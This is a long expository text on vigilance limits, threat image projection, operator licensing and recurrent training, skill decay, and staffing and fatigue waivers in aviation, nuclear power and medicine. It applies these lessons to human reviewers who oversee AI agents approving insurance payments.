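Air traffic controllers work under limits on time on position, which is how long they spend at the radar screen or in the tower without a break. Under the FAA's contract with the controllers' union, controllers in the United States should normally get a break after two hours. Britain's scheme for controllers' hours also sets a two-hour limit, followed by a break of at least 30 minutes, but units with light, irregular traffic can extend the limit to four hours if a longer break follows. European Union rules require each air traffic service to set its own maximum.

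Airport baggage screeners have a much shorter limit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), they should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners can do another job during the 10 minutes, such as searching bags by hand, so airports usually rotate people through the positions at a checkpoint.

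These limits mean each post needs more people. Two hours on and 30 minutes off takes 1.25 people per post, and the screeners' pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off takes 1.5. For a post staffed around the clock all week, that pattern raises the minimum from 4.2 people to 6.3, unless the screeners do other useful work in their ten minutes off.

Buser and colleagues report that the 20-minute limit, which didn't come from research on baggage, probably came from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. Their source is a conversation with an airport security expert. Two studies have since tested the limit with professional screeners. In one of them, a simulation called *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners detected threats as well after 60 minutes as at the start, with or without breaks, though breaks reduced their distress.

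The second was a four-month trial at an international airport. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute rule. In the first group, detection fell over time only when images came quickly. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes. They cite an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a similar pattern. Screeners in that study who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 percent of test threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

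Screeners in the trial could stop whenever they felt tired or unfocused, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the longest ones probably came from people who still felt alert. This biases the results in favour of longer sessions, and a compulsory 40 minutes might go worse. The results do support a limit that gets shorter as the flow gets faster. The European exception for interrupted flows and the British one for light traffic already work roughly this way. The insurance reviewer's queue never stops, so in this respect her job is closer to the screener's than to the radar operator's.

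### Planting false weapons in real bags

Because real threats are rare, airports also show screeners artificial ones. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1 to 4 percent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without it, because there might be a real weapon inside.

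The system also records every hit and miss. In the European Union, a screener whose score falls below a threshold must have extra training. Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predict detection of real items by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through a checkpoint. The data covered four years at one European airport and included about 1.2 million planted images and nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners found the smuggled item in 79 percent of the tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had almost 50 percent higher odds of finding it, which would raise the detection rate from 79 percent to about 85 percent.

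A score needs many planted images before it says much about one person. The airport's screeners needed roughly 100 each for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that scores contain no random error. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about a person's job, testing experts recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. The standard formula for lengthening a test is:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

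where r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes k = 3.9, or about 390 images. The requirement also grew over the four years as scores rose towards 90 percent and screeners became harder to tell apart, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the images. In the last half-year, nobody saw enough of them to reach 0.9.

Planted threats can make people better at finding real ones, but the benefit may be mostly limited to threats like those planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and planted extra targets, four-fifths of them of one letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. The planted targets seem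 to have taught people what to look for, so planting only pistols might do little to help people find an unusual bomb. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't.

A burst of frequent targets has a similar effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that American screeners got better at finding threats after checking a set of bags in which threats were common, and that the gain lasted when threats became rare again. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that such bursts also increase false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. That is a demanding comparison,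 and planted cases might still help a person who works alone.

The method also depends on somebody using the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, found that for every year from 2009 to 2014 some American airports had failed to report their scores, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration hadn't analysed national trends in the scores it did have.

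Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents to check whether the overseer catches them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend compulsory breaks and rotation. They haven't tested these proposals on overseers. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use it to judge performance.

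The insurance company could plant errors fairly easily. If the reviewer decides 400 escalations a day and 2 percent are fakes, she sees eight a day and reaches 100 in under three weeks. The company would have to vary the fakes, or she would learn to spot only one kind of fraud, and make sure it never paid out on an approved fake. It would still need the occasional covert test from outside the system, because screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was planted.

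### Quiet watches and extra people

A control room at 3 a.m. may demand so little of people that their attention drifts, a condition called underload. Baggage studies offer little evidence about it, because even a slow belt brings a steady supply of images. Employers worried about a quiet watch often add a second person, and nuclear crew rules require more than one. The extra person can help in an emergency but may not help the crew notice it sooner. If two people share ten routine tasks an hour, each has only five to keep them alert.

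In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues also found no increase in detection when two people searched together for rare targets. Studies have had mixed results on whether double reading, in which two people check the same image, reduces the effect of rarity. In principle it should, because if two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. But if both miss payments because they know that nearly every payment is fine and the forged letter looks ordinary to them, the figure could stay close to 30 percent. Each may also relax because the other is checking.

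The second person is therefore more useful if they judge the case separately, before seeing the first person's answer. This is consistent with the Halden experiment, where seating the technical advisor in another room avoided groupthink.

Giving a bored watcher extra work is risky, given how a second monitoring job affected Mackworth's volunteers. Combining quiet air traffic sectors avoids this problem, because the extra work is more of the same traffic. Where there is nothing to combine, two people could take turns, one watching for 20 or 30 minutes while the other rests nearby or does something else. This takes the same number of staff as having both watch all night, and Mackworth's experiments with short breaks suggest it would work better.

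## Licences, regular practice and recurrent training

A rested operator on a short watch may notice an alarm at once and still not know what to do about it. Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines address this with three requirements. People must prove their skill before they start the job (qualification), keep doing the job to stay qualified (recency), and practise and pass tests again at fixed intervals, however well they did last time (recurrent training).

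A licence, regular practice and recurrent training cannot replace one another. An operator who qualified five years ago may have spent the last two years away from the control room, and one who has worked every shift since qualifying may never have seen a serious leak.

### The reactor operator's licence

American reactor operators each hold a personal licence from the NRC. Under the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the licence covers one plant, expires after six years and ends if the operator leaves the company. An operator who moves to another plant has to qualify again, although the NRC can waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant.

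Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. The written examination for operators draws on 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and senior operators can face questions on seven more. The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and, usually, a session on a simulator. Candidates must demonstrate a sample of abilities from a list of 13, which includes responding to alarms and working as part of the control room team. Before applying, they must have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator. Applicants who fail can reapply after two months, after six months if they fail again, and after two years for each later failure.

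The topics come from an analysis of the job, which is the first of five steps in what the NRC calls a "systems approach to training". The others are to derive learning objectives from the analysis, build the training around them, test trainees against them, and revise the training according to how people perform at work. At Davis-Besse, for example, analysts would list starting the emergency feedwater system by hand as one of the operator's tasks. The objective would be to press the right pair of buttons while alarms sound, and trainees would drill on a copy of the panel until they could. After an operator pressed the wrong pair in the real emergency, the company would have to find out what was wrong with the drill and revise it.

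Plants must use the same approach for nine other groups of staff, including maintenance workers, shift technical advisors and the unlicensed operators who run equipment around the plant. They must also update the training when the plant or its procedures change, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

### Seven shifts a quarter

A licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep active status, according to the eCFR's *Licenses*. Shifts count only if the operator fills a post that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague isn't enough.

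The minimum is 56 or 60 hours in the post each quarter. An operator who regularly works in a five-crew rotation spends about 33.6 hours a week there, or 437 hours a quarter, and meets the minimum in less than two weeks. The rule matters mostly for managers and instructors who hold a licence but rarely stand watch.

The recency rule also allows long breaks between shifts, because it counts them by calendar quarter. An instructor could work five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and the next five in the last week of June, and stay active despite a break of more than five months. Recurrent training would probably bring the instructor into a simulator in the meantime, but the recency rule doesn't require it.

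An operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, in the position they will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. The company then certifies that the operator's qualifications are current.

The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. The 90-day period moves forward every day, so a pilot can't leave a five-month gap as the instructor could. But pilots may do all three in an advanced simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more, observed by a check pilot, a senior airman approved by the FAA to test others. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst conditions in which the airline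 may land. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

After a lapse, a reactor operator returns to work by completing a set number of supervised hours, whereas a pilot must show they can perform to a set standard, including in an emergency. The pilot's route seems better, because a supervisor would learn very little from 40 quiet hours in a control room about how someone copes with a leak. Neither rule comes with a reason for its numbers, which look like round figures that fit a working rota.

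### Rehearsing failures that almost never happen

Operators train for serious failures during requalification, the nuclear industry's name for recurrent training. Each programme lasts up to 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination during the programme and an operating test every year.

The eCFR also lists 27 manoeuvres and events. Operators must practise twelve of them every year, including coolant leaks, loss of electrical power and the loss of feedwater that began the trouble at Davis-Besse. They must practise the other fifteen every two years, including a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis if the NRC approves.

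Losing a reactor's cooling water is too dangerous to stage for practice, and operators might never experience it in their careers. Simulators let crews practise such events, and let instructors repeat the same event with different crews and compare them. The rules set strict standards for how closely a simulator must match the plant. It must respond as the real plant would in normal running and in accidents, and crews must be able to use the plant's own procedures on it. If applicants use it for their five required manoeuvres, it must also model the latest load of fuel in the reactor, because a fresh core behaves differently from an old one. The company must keep testing the simulator and correct any differences it finds.

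Operators can learn the wrong lesson even from a realistic simulator. During the 2010 fire at the Robinson plant, the operators misjudged the event partly because similar events had usually gone differently in training.

The yearly tests also involve a conflict of interest. The company usually sets and marks them, and an operator who fails leaves it a person short on the rota. The NRC can ask for copies of the tests or give its own, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

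The NRC kept most of these duties in Part 53, its licensing framework for advanced reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Even at "self-reliant" plants, whose safety doesn't depend on people, the employer must train operators from a job analysis, re-examine them regularly on a schedule that the NRC approves, and take anyone who fails off duty until they have retrained and passed (eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*). Instead of following a fixed shift requirement, the employer designs its own programme for keeping people proficient and restoring proficiency after a lapse.

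Part 55, which governs individual licences, may also change. The NRC listed a revision among its coming proposals in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), but the requirements above were still in force in August.

### Airline checks, and training that follows the data

An airline captain must pass a proficiency check in the relevant type of aircraft every 12 months. The captain must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the last six months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, which reproduces the federal rule. Check pilots run the checks, and the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes their job as making sure that crew members meet the standard before they leave training and keep meeting it afterwards. The manoeuvres come from a set list, and airlines may use an approved simulator for those the rules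 would otherwise require in flight, as CustomsMobile's *Proficiency Check Requirements* shows.

According to the eCFR, a pilot who takes a flight check in the month before or after it is due counts as having taken it on time. Two annual checks can therefore be almost 15 months apart, for example if a pilot whose check is due each June takes it on 1 May one year and 31 July the next.

Fixed lists and intervals are easy to enforce, but they don't vary by airline or skill. Since 1990 the FAA has offered a voluntary alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. An airline analyses its own pilots' jobs task by task, sets a standard for each task and proposes how and how often to train it. The FAA has to agree that the result is at least as safe as the rules it replaces. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program (AQP)*, airlines then report performance data every month and use it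 to change the training.

The programme includes a "First Look", in which instructors assess a crew on chosen tasks at the start of recurrent training, before any briefing or practice. According to the eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program*, the purpose is to detect skills that have declined, partly because of the time since the last session. A First Look gives a better indication of how pilots would have handled an emergency the day before than an ordinary check held after a morning's practice.

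A training cycle starts at no more than 24 months, and the FAA can extend it to 36 if the airline shows that its results warrant this. If an airline chooses to check captains on ordinary flights without notice, every captain must have at least one such check in 24 months, and the airline must carry out at least half as many checks each year as it has captains. Longer cycles cost less, which gives airlines a reason to want good results, so it is essential that the FAA has access to the figures. Fatigue management systems based on an airline's own data have the same problem.

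Evidence-based training applies similar reasoning to the choice of scenarios. ICAO set out the method in a manual in 2013. Analysts use accident and incident reports, recorded data from ordinary flights and training results to find which situations give pilots the most trouble in each generation of aircraft. Pilots then practise those situations more often in the simulator. Instructors first watch a crew handle a realistic flight, then train the crew in the areas where it was weak. They grade general abilities, such as decision-making and managing workload, as well as particular manoeuvres.

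This should direct training time towards real dangers better than a list drawn up for older aircraft. However, accidents are so rare that the records contain few examples of any one failure, and none of failures that haven't happened yet.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

All of these rules matter more as machines take over the routine work. Bainbridge warned in a 1983 paper that operators who spend months watching lose their skill through lack of practice.

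People need practice to control a process smoothly. An operator who hasn't practised for months tends to overcorrect, wait to see what happens and correct again. Thinking skills also depend on use. People recall knowledge more easily if they need it often, and they learn to handle unusual situations by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom theory can't replace. Automation takes away the ordinary work that builds both kinds of skill, but operators still have to take over when the automation fails.

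Bainbridge added that the damage could stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as responses to particular failures.

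The argument assumes that skills fade without use and that supervising a machine doesn't count as use. Both assumptions are open to measurement.

### What happened to pilots' skills

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

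Two years later, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

The studies disagree somewhat about hand skills, perhaps because a precise measurement picks up declines that an overall grade misses. Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, so their results could reflect a lack of flying as much as a reliance on automation. Either way, the second study suggests that a pilot who meets the recency rule of three landings in 90 days may still be noticeably rusty, and the first suggests that counting landings misses the skills most likely to fade.

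### What happened to endoscopists' skills

Medicine provides a more direct comparison with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots as they appear.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* it in the three months before and the three months after it came into routine use. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

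However, doctors were not randomly assigned to have AI in their clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer-term trend could explain the fall. It found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also urges caution about the result.

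In a later trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They used a different measure, the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which tends to rise and fall with the adenoma rate.

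| Country | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after the software was gone. The inexperienced ones found more polyps while they had it, but they didn't keep a significant gain. (Their last figure looks higher than the first, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis took account of which doctor did each examination.)

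The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it can't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from odds 24 percent lower to odds 12 percent higher. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, that means a final rate between about 23 and 31 percent, so a drop of 5 points is just within the interval. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about any of them. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

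The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they never came to rely on it, so their own skills had little reason to decline. The Polish doctors may have relied on it more, or they may have seen different patients. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but nobody knows how large it is, and the two studies don't show that it is inevitable.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. They ask employers to protect staff's skill in the underlying work. Their strongest point is about newcomers, who may never build up that skill if AI does the work from the start. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of operators. Neither endoscopy study tested it, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctor had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the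 trial began.

### An equivalent for AI overseers

An insurance company could build similar rules for the reviewer on its approval queue. Qualification would start with an analysis of her job, which is to spot a bad payment behind a plausible summary. She would then have to pass a test made up of known failures, such as a forged bank letter, a duplicate claim, or a summary that leaves out the one document that contradicts it. Like a reactor operator's licence, the qualification would cover one system, because a reviewer who knows how one company's agents go wrong doesn't necessarily know how another's do. It would be much more specific than the general AI literacy that the EU's AI Act addresses.

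Counting approvals wouldn't be enough to show that a reviewer has kept in practice, since approving is the part of the job that needs the least practice. She should also settle some claims herself, from the original documents and without seeing the agent's answer. If each claim takes half an hour, five a week would take two and a half hours, or about 6 percent of a 40-hour week. The company could also learn about the agents by comparing their decisions with hers.

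The company could re-examine reviewers as in the First Look, testing them before any refresher course. It could also plant errors in the live queue to measure their performance between tests. Anyone who failed would stop approving payments until they had retrained and passed, as at the self-reliant reactors.

The company would also have to retest reviewers when the AI changes. A new model may make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to catch, and a change to an agent's instructions or permissions could have the same effect. Before a new version issued any payments, the company would run it on old claims, collect its errors and test the reviewers on them. If testing took each reviewer half a day and the company changed models every three months, each reviewer would spend two days a year on it.

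Parts of the nuclear and airline training systems have no counterpart yet in AI oversight. A reactor follows well-understood physics, and its simulator needs a new core model only when the plant refuels. An AI vendor can replace a model several times a year, and nobody has drawn up a list of what might go wrong with it. Rehearsal is easier with AI in one respect, because a company can run the actual agents on invented claims, while a reactor owner can't rehearse a meltdown on the actual reactor. But the agents are right nearly every time, so it might take thousands of invented claims to produce one instructive failure. AI oversight also lacks the shared accident records that evidence-based training relies on, and an outside examiner, like the NRC or an FAA-approved check pilot, to decide what counts as passing.

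It isn't clear how often to retest, because nobody has measured how quickly a reviewer's skill fades. First Look results would be an easy way to find out. Until then, Bainbridge's advice about unknown faults is probably the safest guide. Learning to recognise last month's forged letter may not help a reviewer catch the next one, but always comparing the account number with the customer's own file gives them a chance of catching both.

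## What happens when staff or rest run short

A plant ends up a person short when an operator fails a requalification test, falls ill or resigns. The employer can then stop or slow the work, get permission to exceed a limit in a particular case (a waiver), get the limit itself relaxed, or carry on and hope that nothing happens. Rules on staffing and rest guarantee very little if a shortfall has no consequences for the employer.

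### One controller at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, most of them Russian schoolchildren. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, was controlling that airspace from Zurich. One of its two controllers on duty had gone to rest once the evening traffic thinned out, leaving his colleague to cover both workstations.

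Technicians were working on the computer and telephone systems that night, which disabled a warning that should have appeared on the controller's screen. He was also handling a late flight into Friedrichshafen and couldn't reach the airport by phone. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried to call him but couldn't get through. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard warning system then instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's system instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

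German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending as the immediate causes. They also found that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. This was in effect a permanent waiver that nobody had formally approved, so nobody had to judge whether one controller was enough on a night when technicians had taken down the phones. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007.

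Taking turns to rest on a quiet night works only if the person resting comes back when the work picks up. In Zurich, the second controller had left for most of the night.

### Stopping or slowing the work

In March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant with two working reactors. The control room had enough licensed people, but the NRC found that some of them, including supervisors, had been sleeping or otherwise not paying attention for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. On 31 March it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the reactor that was running and to keep the other one, already down for refueling, out of service. Neither ran again until 1989. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million and fined some of the operators personally.

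In its restart plan, Philadelphia Electric looked beyond the operators' behaviour and blamed poor management and its own failure to train replacement operators in time, so a staff shortage was part of the problem. Losing two years of output gives any plant owner a strong reason to keep the night shift awake. But the NRC ordered the shutdown only after operators had been sleeping on duty for months, even though it had inspectors based at the site.

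When staff run short, air traffic managers can reduce traffic instead of stopping it. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, controllers had to work without pay, and many facilities were short-staffed. The FAA (2025) said that unpredictable staff shortages were "driving fatigue" and that it was concerned about the system's ability to handle the current volume of flights. Five weeks into the shutdown, it ordered airlines to cut domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 airports. It planned to start with a 4 percent cut on 7 November and reach 10 percent a week later. It also banned parachute jumps near short-staffed facilities and allowed commercial space launches only at night.

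The flight cuts never reached 10 percent. According to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, staffing was returning to normal, so the agency held the cuts at 6 percent, lowered them to 3 percent and then dropped them. Nobody knows whether they prevented an accident, but they put the burden of the shortage on airlines and passengers, who could see it, and eased the workload of the controllers still at work.

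### Waivers at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant can let someone exceed the work-hour limits without asking the NRC, as long as it follows the steps in 10 CFR 26.207, *Waivers and exceptions* (eCFR). Suppose an operator has worked since 6 a.m. and will reach her 16-hour limit at 10 p.m. The colleague due to relieve her has had a car accident, and if the operator leaves, the shift will fall below its minimum crew.

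1. The operations shift manager, or a senior manager of the site, must decide that keeping her on is necessary to prevent or reduce a condition that threatens safety. For a security officer, the security shift manager can decide that the site's security requires it. Cost and convenience aren't valid reasons.
2. A trained supervisor must assess her face to face and conclude that she can do the work safely. This supervisor must be qualified to direct her work, or at least to oversee it if nobody on site can direct it. The assessment covers her hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of day, the harm a tired mistake could do, and whether she should work only under certain conditions.
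3. The assessment can't take place more than four hours before the extra work begins, which here means no earlier than 6 p.m. How alert she seemed at lunchtime says little about how she will be at midnight.
4. The plant must record why it needed the waiver, what work it covers, how long it lasts and why the managers thought it was safe.

During a declared emergency the limits don't apply, so the plant needs no waiver. Since March 2026, supervisors at plants licensed under Part 53 have been able to do the assessment remotely if a trained person is in the room with the worker.

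The procedure doesn't cap the extra hours, and it leaves the decision to people who need the post filled that night. The operator may want the overtime or feel that she can't let her crew down, though her right to say that she is too tired gives her some protection. Employers are supposed to rely on waivers only for circumstances they couldn't reasonably have controlled, which would cover a car accident but probably not a post vacant for a year. But this duty applies only "to the extent practicable", which gives a short-staffed employer room to argue for waivers in other cases.

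### From pandemic exemptions to a permanent option

A waiver covers one person's work for a set time. A plant that wants to change the limits for its whole staff has to ask the NRC for an exemption. On 28 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the agency set out a fast process for temporary exemptions, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements*. Each plant had to apply and use other controls to manage fatigue. The NRC argued that electricity is part of the nation's critical infrastructure and that more flexible hours would help keep the power on. In November 2020 it explained how plants could keep using the process into 2021.

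Plants can also get exemptions outside national emergencies. One, recorded in a Federal Register notice from early 2026, lets the Palisades plant in Michigan use outage hours for 60 days. These are the looser limits that normally apply when a plant shuts down a reactor for refueling or repairs. Operators doing outage work need only three days off in every 15, so they can work about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. Palisades closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, then set out to reopen it. A company plans the restart of a closed plant years ahead, so the case for extra hours is weaker there than in a pandemic.

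In June 2026 the NRC proposed to turn the pandemic terms into a permanent option that plants could use without applying. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would allow it in a "sequestration event", when staff have to stay on site because of conditions outside the plant's control, such as severe weather, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure. The limits would change as follows:

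| Limit | Ordinary rule | Proposed for staff kept on site |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Hours in any 48 | 26 | No limit |
| Hours in any 7 days | 72 | 86 |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Longer break | 34 hours in any nine days | None, but no more than 14 days in a row of 12-hour shifts |
| Control over several weeks | Average of 54 hours a week, or minimum days off | Six days off in any 30 |

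Six days off in 30 leaves 24 working days, so people on 12-hour shifts could again average about 67 hours a week. The plant would have to record its reasons and return to the ordinary limits as soon as practicable, and no later than 60 days after the event began. It would need an exemption to continue longer.

This option is fairly easy to justify in a hurricane, when relief crews can't cross flooded roads and someone has to watch the reactor even after it shuts down. People who sleep at the plant also don't spend part of their ten hours off traveling, though they may be sleeping on camp beds and worrying about their families. The option is harder to justify for 60 days, which is much longer than a storm lasts. In explaining the change, the NRC cites the pandemic exemptions as its model but gives no data on how tired people became under them.

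The same proposal would end the annual reports in which plants tell the NRC about waivers and fatigue. The agency says the reports have shown few waivers, and a downward trend since the requirements took effect in 2009, and takes this as proof that the limits work. The figures are good evidence that plants can comply with the limits but weaker evidence about fatigue, because limits that allow a 72-hour week will seldom constrain a plant. Plants would still keep the records for inspectors, but without the reports a rise in waivers would be harder to notice.

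The wider package also covers security and drug testing. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended it as "eliminating unnecessary burden without compromising security" (NRC, 2026). The agency expects it to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The public originally had until 27 July to comment, but the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) extended the deadline.

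### Lighter rules for microreactors

Another NRC proposal, published on 1 May 2026, would create a licensing path called Part 57 for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would do little harm. Some of these small reactors would run at remote sites such as mines, with few staff and a lot of automation. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, their owners could make sure that people are fit for duty by following the existing rules, using a new, more flexible set that allows more remote observation and assessment, or designing their own programme. An owner's own programme presumably wouldn't need to include the fixed limits on hours.

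To design its own programme, an owner would have to show either that the reactor needs no operator action to keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem, or that no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push the dose above 1 rem. An average American receives roughly that much from all sources in a year and a half. The owner would also have to convince the NRC that the programme suits the plant's risks and that the owner would carry it out effectively.

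The NRC expects Part 57 to save billions of dollars, mainly because companies would need fewer exemptions and reviews would be simpler. The NRC (2026) says a presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. Both proposals still seem to have been pending on 22 October, when Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reported that the NRC had finalised a different rule, which it called the first major change to reactor regulations since the president ordered faster reviews.

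Part 57 would relax the rules because a tired operator at such a plant could do less damage, which is a much better reason than a lack of people. An insurance company could relax its approval rules for either reason. If it finds that mistaken refunds under $20 do little harm, it can sensibly stop holding them for review. But suppose two of its three reviewers are off sick, and a manager shortens the queue by raising the amount above which the software holds a payment. The manager could do this in about a minute without a regulator's permission, even though the payments are as risky as before and fewer people are checking them.

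### The controllers' rest rule for 2026

The FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, have already relaxed a rest rule because there weren't enough people to follow it. The rule began as an order from the FAA's administrator for longer breaks between shifts, which the agency put on hold two weeks later for talks with the union (FAA, 2024). The agreement they reached in July 2024 included 12 hours off both before and after a midnight shift (NATCA, 2024).

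The two sides also agreed that the FAA would reduce traffic to match if the longer breaks left a shift short, according to a copy of the union's summary posted on a controllers' forum as *New time off between shifts mandate. Big change*. On paper, then, controllers would keep their rest during a shortage.

A year later they suspended part of the rule instead. Their agreement cuts the rest required before a midnight shift from 12 hours to the ordinary 10 for the 2026 schedules. Controllers still get 12 hours off after a midnight shift. In NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update*, the union's president, Nick Daniels, wrote that the 12 hours before the shift were straining schedules at facilities already short of people, and that staffing needed time to improve. One sentence in his letter says the rest *after* the shift is paused, but the agreement and the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025)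 both make clear that it is the rest before.

A controller can now finish a day shift at 1 p.m. and start a midnight shift at 11 p.m. the same day. This makes the tiring end of the 2-2-1 rotation easier to schedule again, although the last break is still two hours longer than the old eight-hour one. NATCA (2024) reported that the two sides had agreed that year to look for alternatives that would eliminate the rotation. In 2025 they promised only to review ways to manage the fatigue it causes, in time for the 2027 schedules.

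FAA officials said the change would make facilities easier to staff without undermining efforts to keep controllers rested and alert, according to Vasile in *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. Ten hours of rest is within the range that the FAA's scientific panel suggested before ordinary shifts, but the panel wanted longer breaks before midnight shifts. The agency and the union gave up the extra rest where the evidence for it was strongest. They asked local managers and union representatives to consider schedules of four 10-hour shifts to reduce fatigue. The FAA's suspension order expires on 31 December 2026.

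### How a shortage feeds itself

Suppose five people staff one post around the clock, each working 40 hours a week, including 6.4 hours of training and other duties. If one person resigns and the other four cover the gap, each works 168 ÷ 4 + 6.4 = 48.4 hours a week, an increase of 8.4 hours. If another leaves, the remaining three each work 62.4 hours, a further increase of 14. Longer weeks make people more tired, and tired people are more likely to call in sick or leave, which creates more overtime for everyone else.

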